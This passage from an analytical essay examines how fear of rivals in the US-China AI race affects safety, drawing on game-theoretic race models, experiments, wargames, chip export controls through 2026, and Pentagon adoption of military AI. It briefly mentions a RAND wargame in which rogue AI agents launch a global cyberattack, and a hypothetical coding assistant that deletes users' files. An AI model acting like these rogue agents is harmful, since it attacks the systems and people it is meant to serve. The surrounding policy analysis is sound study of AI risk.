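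The formula also implies that an increase in fear reduces safety most when there was little fear to begin with. With a lead of 0.2, raising e from 0.25 to 0.45 cuts the leader's safety from 0.8 to about 0.44. Raising e by the same amount, from 0.8 to 1, cuts it only from 0.25 to 0.2. Two governments that already expect the worst of each other may therefore have little safety left to lose in this way.

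A longer lead makes the leader safer. When the laggard's enmity (e) is 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if enmity also doubles, to 1, safety stays at 0.4. So a measure that holds a rival back, such as a limit on chip exports, makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the rival's fear. I expect it to be hard to increase the lead without increasing the fear, since a country usually notices when another is trying to hold it back.

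The standard historical example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and although calculations suggested this was very unlikely, some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to fear of a German bomb. They also note, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Something other than fear of a German bomb must have kept the project going by then.

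### Why a rival's intentions are hard to read

How much a country fears a rival's victory depends on what it thinks the rival would do with the technology. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) asks why this is so hard to judge. Kot focuses on "distinguishability", or how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. The harder these uses are to tell apart, the worse the security dilemma becomes.

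Some of the difficulty comes from AI itself, because the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes. Kot also points to two features of the country that owns the equipment. The first is how far private companies have to serve the state's aims, because a government can press obedient companies to hand over technology for military use. The second is how closely civilian and military industries work together, because close ties let advances in one spread to the other. China scores high on both in Kot's account, and American officials gradually stopped trusting the distinction between civilian and military buyers there.

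Kot warns that studying a single case limits what the thesis can prove. The thesis is also better evidence of how American officials see China than of what China intends. Even so, it explains how enmity can rise without either side doing anything hostile. The argument should also apply to how China sees the United States. Palantir and Scale AI sell AI services to the American armed forces, so an analyst in Beijing has some reason to doubt that civilian and military AI are separate in the United States. In the Armstrong model, if China is behind, that analyst's fear determines how much care the leader takes.

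### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

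| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case, but nobody can arrange it. The more practical comparison is between the lower two rows, and which of those is safer depends on the circumstances. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety could change the winner, whereas when each team knows only its own capability, it comes from weak teams that gamble on cutting safety.

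In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if small advantages in performance nearly always settle it. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting a corner noticeably improves a team's odds, whereas it barely changes them in a race that depends mostly on luck. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk. That applies to talk of a decisive strategic advantage, which makes the race look more decisive and defeat look worse.

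During the missile race of the 1950s, the United States mistakenly believed it was behind. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their own 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. The case shows a leader racing hard because it thought it was behind, though it is better evidence of haste than of carelessness. It also gives some reason to worry about Pew's finding that more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is.

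Fudenberg and Koh (2026) favour openness more firmly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes it. If the danger beyond the threshold is low, the firms always race. If it is high, constant racing can't last, because each firm does better by holding back. If it is moderate, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

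Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other, which is why openness doesn't help them sustain restraint. Real developers watch one another and adjust, so I find the newer model more convincing on this point.

In the middle case, threat-based framing can also do harm by leading each side to assume that the other will race whatever happens. Both will then race, even though both could have held back and neither fears losing more than before. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, and rejects it.

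### When safety research or a longer lead backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide when to use a new technology and how carefully. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Either state may win or cause a disaster that harms both.

In the race model from the first section, safety research can raise the overall risk. In one example, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If using the most powerful version of the technology carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state uses it at any stage before someone has mastered the technology. If research brings that risk below about 17%, both use it at once. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total danger, because both states would start using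 a version that is still dangerous. Further improvements do reduce the total, since both states are already using it.

This effect is weaker when enmity is high, because states that fear each other will use dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer helps. Fear of a rival might therefore make safety research more valuable but developers less willing to pay for it.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a longer lead is not always safer. When enmity is moderate, the state behind waits until it has caught up before gambling with safety, so a wide gap is safer than a tie. When enmity is high and the state behind has a fair chance of success with what it already has, it gambles straight away, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader have too much to lose by cheating, but a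 runner a little way back may be desperate enough to try it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review that the first section drew on, credits this model with showing the particular dangers of closely matched rivals, which describes only the result for moderate enmity.

The results depend on the values chosen for made-up quantities, and nobody knows which values fit the United States and China. The effect of enmity seems to hold across these models. Stafford and colleagues found that more enmity either raised the risk of disaster or left it unchanged, while most other factors could raise or lower it.

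### Races with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front won a prize, but might lose everything if they had often chosen Unsafe. The chance of this was at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

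The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who like risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 players, the rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after two Safe moves, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence.

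The pattern fits the models, in which the laggard takes less care than the leader and each side responds to the other. But the experiment didn't test enmity. Players' only reason to fear a rival's victory was that they would miss the prize, and an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. A test of enmity would vary how much a player loses when the other side wins.

Role-playing games are richer and much less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, teams typically play the governments of the United States and China and two AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics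 and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

The export block and the higher risk of war deserve different weight as evidence. Experienced people chose to block the exports, which suggests that the move comes naturally to someone in that position, at least in a game about a race. The moderator introduced the higher risk of war, so it reflects what the game's designers believe. Games like this can reveal options and pressures that a formal model leaves out, but they can't show how likely any outcome is.

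A game run by RAND comes closer to testing how the description of a threat affects the response to it. Its players had to advise the American president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, even though the computers had failed in the same way in each case.

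### What if safety helps a developer win?

Taking care doesn't always slow a developer down, although all of these models assume it does. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, a commenter objected that teams need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. Few customers would want a coding assistant that deletes their files, and an army has little use for a drone that attacks its own side.

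This objection limits how far fear can reduce safety, but fear still reduces it. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. Both teams will then take at least that much care. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can add another 0.2, because the laggard can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution that slows it down. As enmity rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and it stays there when enmity reaches 1. Without this assumption, the leader's safety fell to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and to 0.2 at an enmity of 1.

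How well competition protects safety depends on the kind of safety. Customers notice unreliable software quickly, so competition should encourage developers to fix it. They are much less likely to notice that a developer skipped a month of tests for rare or hidden misbehaviour, and those tests matter most for preventing loss of control. Stafford and colleagues similarly argue that a weapon design that helps a state win may also reduce some shared risks, but can still leave a trade-off with others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race takes time away from alignment research and makes it harder for rivals to work on it together, problems that no single developer could fix through good engineering.

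### What if countries aren't single players?

Companies build most of the leading AI models, and they compete at home as well as abroad. Many models of the AI race, however, include only two players, the United States and China. Root (2026) takes this approach in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does too, and lists the omission of private companies and smaller states among its limitations.

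Adding players usually raises the predicted risk. In the Armstrong model, with enmity at 1 and every team's capability public, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago News, a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

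Developers can race and take less care without fearing a foreign enemy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Gan assumes that racing takes them through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend that period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they show that profit alone could drive a very fast race. This is the most serious problem for the idea that threat-based framing causes carelessness, because companies might behave in much the same way if nobody had mentioned China.

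Companies have trouble escaping such a race on their own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

A government could impose that rule on the companies within its borders. Fear of a foreign rival probably matters most here, because officials who think a limit would let China win have a strong reason not to set one. The companies would race one another for money even without that fear, but it would keep the government from slowing them down.

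## Did this fear produce the chip export controls, and what have they done to the race?

The United States has tried to slow China's AI development mainly through export controls, which limit who may buy the chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. One reason for the controls was fear of what China would do with AI, but American officials also wanted a bigger lead over China for its own sake. By 2025, some officials were citing the race as a reason to sell China more chips.

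### The first controls

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them. The bureau would refuse most applications by default. The rule also covered foreign factories that use American technology. According to the law journal note *United States Announces Export Controls*, every high-end chip in the world has some link to the United States, so the rule left China with hardly any legal supplier.

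Other parts of the rule aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made any of the following:

- advanced processors, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- working memory, at 18 nanometres or less
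- storage chips with 128 layers or more

The bureau would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories, but would consider those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories develop or make chips.

The equipment controls took effect on the day the bureau filed them. The bureau skipped a procedure that would have let the public comment first, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. In securitization theory, this counts as an exceptional measure, though a mild one, since the bureau accepted comments afterwards.

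A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed several loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. One change, in force since November 2023, requires a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a branch outside China. The bureau reminded exporters of this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

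### Reversals from 2025 to late 2026

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025).

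The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The government promised a replacement but had issued none by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. The administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

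The official rule followed in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. Sellers also couldn't divert factory capacity from American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million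 units of total processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading product in 2022.

The new rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, though it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. At the start of December 2026, the United States therefore had controls on chips, chip-making equipment and rented computing, but none specifically on models. H200 sales to China remained possible under licence, but Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

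### How far was misuse the reason?

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out an aim that went well beyond preventing misuse. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document". A policy against misuse has to identify which chips are dangerous in the wrong hands, but Sullivan's aim has no such threshold, because a bigger lead always serves it better.

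Later official statements mixed the two aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified the AI Diffusion Rule by citing the danger of cyberattacks and mass surveillance and the need to keep the world's AI on "American rails". The Commerce Department's press release also cited the danger of chemical and biological weapons, according to Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion*. Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a commercial reason for allowing H20 sales, telling CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted" to American technology, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

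| Statement or rule | Harmful uses named | Aims for the lead or the market |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Competitors turning American technology "against us or their own people" | The largest possible lead in key chips |
| First controls, October 2022 | Design of nuclear weapons and missiles, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems, surveillance | No explicit aim, though the rule notes China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
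| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance | The world's AI running on American technology |
| Lutnick on H20 sales, 2025 | None | Chinese dependence on American technology |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms, disinformation | Undermining the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models |

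Misuse by the Chinese state is the most consistent reason given in the official rules, but that is weak evidence of how much it mattered. Because the bureau has the power to restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, an official who mainly wanted to protect an American industry would have had to give much the same reasons.

The design of the rules is more revealing, because the 2022 controls covered all of China rather than just its armed forces, which fits the aim of a general lead. But the bureau said that China's policy of joining its civilian and military industries made it too hard to tell which buyers were safe, which fits a fear of misuse as well. Much of the weapons work the bureau described, such as simulating nuclear explosions, needs powerful computers even without AI.

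The 2026 rule is also mixed evidence on whether fear of misuse produced the controls. It exempts commercial "recommender" systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, on the ground that they don't pose the same threat. Recommenders are central to the business of China's large internet companies, so a rule meant to cripple those companies would be unlikely to exempt these systems.

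The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that no military-linked Chinese company would send sensitive data to a foreign data centre. If so, a ban on renting chips abroad mostly affects civilian developers. But the bureau was concerned that companies could use the rented chips to train models capable of military work. A company could train such a model on non-sensitive data in Malaysia, then let the Chinese army use it in China.

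Fear that China would reach AGI first is much harder to find in the official record. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the 2022 press release mentions AGI. The 2026 rule refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout, but only because an executive order had made this the government's name for AI. An essay in The Cairo Review attributes the fear to the people who shaped the policy. It says that in 2021 and 2022 they wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and that they gradually narrowed their concern to China, which might misuse AI or use AGI to gain a strategic advantage. The essay is by a critic of the controls, but its account matches the earlier evidence that some of Biden's advisers came to China policy through concern about catastrophe.

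Terrorism seems to have mattered least. Terrorists would need a finished model rather than thousands of chips, so the control on model weights was the part of the policy most relevant to them. The government never enforced that control, which covered only closed models and left anyone free to download an open one.

Fear of misuse was probably a sincere reason for restricting chips, and it explains some of the exemptions. The desire for a lead in AI probably explains more of the controls' breadth, since they covered civilian buyers throughout China from 2022 and by late 2026 also applied to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

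### One race, two opposite policies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on its cover. Around the same time, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had personally lobbied Trump, arguing that America was better off with China depending on American chips than doing without them.

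Security experts and officials from Trump's first term replied in a letter to Lutnick that the sales endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. Both sides wanted the United States to win, but they disagreed about whether selling chips to Chinese developers would make them stronger rivals or more dependent on American technology.

The push to sell more chips abroad began suddenly in 2025. When the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy that March, no major technology company proposed giving China access to the leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World. It argues that companies began to look abroad because they had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls. A few months later, Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but urged the country not to miss its chance to spread American technology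 around the world.

The same disagreement divided the government in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". A scandal linking Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, had also drawn heavy scrutiny from both parties, so politics may explain the rule's timing better than any new evidence of misuse.

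This weakens the second link in the suspected chain, from fear to policy. Talk of a race made it easier to argue for some action on chips, but officials could use it to defend whichever action they or their allies in industry preferred. Neither of the two policies requires American developers to take more care.

### What the controls have done

The controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 and far more efficient, according to Phenomenal World. The controls may still have had an effect, because without them Chinese developers might have caught up fully or moved ahead. The Cairo Review reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Anthropic supports the controls.

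The controls cannot account for all of any American lead, because American companies also spend more on AI. Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion, while four American companies alone were spending $320 billion. Many of China's new data centres were also underused, which suggests that a shortage of chips was not the only thing holding Chinese developers back.

Phenomenal World draws a harsher conclusion from R1. Either DeepSeek built it without restricted chips, which would show that China doesn't need them, or it obtained them illegally, which would show that the ban doesn't work. This is a good argument against the view that the controls would stop Chinese AI altogether, but it is less persuasive against the claim that they slow it down, since a company can be inventive and still be short of chips.

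Smuggling and renting have weakened the controls. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their computing power to Chinese technology companies.

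On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced stricter checks that will require companies renting out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the new rule, an early sign that it has had some effect. But data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the service, so almost all the evidence on the controls so far comes from a period when a lot of restricted computing power still reached Chinese companies.

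The controls probably also encouraged China to make its own chips. According to Phenomenal World, the main Chinese chip companies were rapidly expanding research on and production of advanced AI chips by late 2025, and the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But China had begun to seek self-sufficiency before 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the expansion the controls caused.

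Offers to sell chips had a similar effect. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials because it reminded them of the opium that Britain forced China to import in the nineteenth century. They told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. If Beijing turns down American chips when Washington offers them, ending the controls would not necessarily end China's drive to do without American chips.

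### Time for safety, or a reason to hurry?

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead lets American developers be more careful. For this to work, the controls have to slow China down, the United States has to gain a longer lead, and its developers have to use some of that lead to work on safety. The first two steps are plausible, though hard to measure while so many chips still reach China. The export rules leave the third entirely to the companies, which also face American competitors.

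Some supporters also hope that the controls will lead to cooperation. The Cairo Review quotes the idea that isolating the worst adversaries could make it in their interest to accept the same bargain as everyone else. On this view, China will agree to limits on AI only once it has given up hope of winning the race.

Critics expect the controls to make China speed up its AI development and retaliate. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American measures push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The Cairo Review argues that global AI safety rules can't work without China and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. It also cites a 2017 warning from Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic and supports the controls, that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety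 catastrophes".

The record doesn't fully support the critics either. In early October 2025, China announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. By then the United States had relaxed its ban on the H20 chip, though the two countries were also fighting over tariffs. Scientific contact continued too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, China presented a new network of organisations working on AI safety.

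Both claims could also be true. In the race model from the previous section, a longer lead doesn't make the leader safer if the rival's fear of losing grows in the same proportion.

The repeated changes in American policy make it possible to test the two claims. If the controls lengthen the American lead, Chinese models should fall further behind in the year or so after each tightening and narrow the gap after each relaxation, allowing for stockpiled and smuggled chips. The November 2026 rule should be the best test, if the government enforces it.

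To show that the controls had made anyone safer, researchers would need to find both a longer Chinese lag and American developers using the extra time for safety. Developers might, for example, test models for longer before release when their Chinese rivals were further behind. It would be especially good evidence if a company delayed a model and gave its lead over China as the reason. If testing times stayed the same or fell while the lead grew, the controls would have given developers extra time that they didn't use for safety.

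Researchers could test whether the controls provoked China by comparing its spending on AI chips with its spending on other technologies it wants to make at home but the United States doesn't restrict. If only chip spending jumped after each new control, that would suggest the controls had caused it. Researchers could also check whether Chinese officials cancelled safety talks more often after new chip rules than after other disputes, such as those over tariffs. The November rule came out as Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), so China's conduct in those talks may provide some of this evidence.

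## Has it sped up military use of AI, and at what cost to testing?

A government can respond to a rival's AI by using export controls to slow the rival down, but it can also put more AI into its own armed forces. The United States expanded its military use of AI gradually after 2021 and very quickly in 2026. In between, it cut more than half the staff of the office that checks whether new weapons work.

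### From $8 billion to $54 billion

In its final report in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for roughly $1 billion.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. It required the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus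 on Maven* (2026), the department moved to give stable funding to Maven, a Palantir system for running combat operations, which every regional command was already using.

Inside Government Contracts reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million. All the drone and counter-drone requests totaled about $74 billion. Congress can cut these requests, and much of the money would presumably buy aircraft and boats rather than AI, so these figures aren't comparable with the commission's $8 billion for research.

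In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". In July, Hegseth put most drone programmes under a single manager, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and in September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't pass the necessary legislation.

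| Step | Date | Threat or reason cited |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's final report | March 2021 | China could overtake the United States in AI |
| Replicator | August 2023 | China has more ships, missiles and troops |
| Hegseth's AI strategy | January 2026 | A "race" with unnamed adversaries |
| Presidential memo | June 2026 | Competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties |
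| Single manager for drones | July 2026 | Adversaries make millions of unmanned systems a year |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | September 2026 | Cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons |

Most of these reasons concern a rival's strength. The June memo comes closest to warning about misuse, but gives no evidence for its claim about competitors. Neither that memo nor the January strategy names China or mentions terrorists. The figure of millions comes from a Pentagon spokesman quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*, and covers all adversaries and every kind of unmanned system.

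According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior military leaders have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. Fear of a rival probably helped to justify the increase in funding, but it can't explain the timing, because the commission was already warning about China in 2019. The huge funding request came seven years later, after a change of president and after the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do.

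### What is China doing?

China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. They estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, for purposes such as analysing intelligence, maintaining equipment and steering autonomous vehicles. Laboratories linked to the military were also working on software that recognises targets. The competition that American officials describe is therefore real, though these figures are old and leave out secret contracts.

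For a 2024 study at the same centre, Sam Bresnick read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. In them, Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. These concerns don't fit the June memo's picture of careless competitors very well, although armed forces may ignore what experts write in journals.

### How the military judges whether a system is safe

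The Pentagon's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe its approach as eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from the rest. Under the standard's 2012 edition, a team developing a system works roughly as follows:

1. It lists the hazards, such as a gun turret that fires on friendly troops.
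2. It rates how severe each hazard would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely, from improbable to frequent.
3. It combines the two ratings into a risk level: low, medium, serious or high.
4. It reduces the risk, preferably by changing the design. Warnings and training are the last resort.
5. It asks an official to accept whatever risk remains. The higher the risk, the more senior the official has to be.

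The standard sets stricter requirements for software that has more freedom to act. Engineers must analyse the software's design and code, as well as test it in depth, if it controls dangerous hardware, a failure could kill someone, and nobody would have time to intervene. Such analysis is poorly suited to large language models, because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than code an engineer can read.

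Other industries often set the accepted threshold as a number. On a common scale of "safety integrity levels", a protective system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed, compared with once in 10 at the loosest level.

Confirming that a system meets a strict limit on failures takes a lot of testing. A tester would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 times. If each new model needs its own trials, a 30-day deadline means running 1,000 a day. No army can stage that many realistic exercises, though a computer can easily simulate that many cases.

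### The argument that race talk loosens the limits

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers are replacing these thresholds with looser ones and using an arms race with China as the excuse. They contrast this with how the United States handled nuclear technology during a real arms race.

Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb, moved into commercial nuclear power and helped to found the formal analysis of risk. Starr recommended that the risk from nuclear power should at most equal the risks people accept in everyday life, about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. That upper bound is fairly loose, since Americans die on the roads at about the same rate. His proposed design target was far stricter, at 1 death per 100 million people a year. (Khlaaf and Myers West's text also gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million,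 but it works out at 0.01.)

Starr supported dropping the bomb on Japan, so he cared about national security. But he thought that in a democracy an engineer's job ends with measuring a risk, and that the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts made that decision themselves.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no legislature or regulator has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so developers and AI safety organisations have decided for themselves. These groups justify accepting more risk by saying that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and some also cite threats to humanity's survival. Khlaaf and Myers West believe this lets people with a financial interest in what is decided make life-and-death choices.

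The developers also use safety-engineering terms in a weaker sense. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The threshold is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the threshold. They also criticise safety cases that are built on claims that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but give no figure for how likely one may be.

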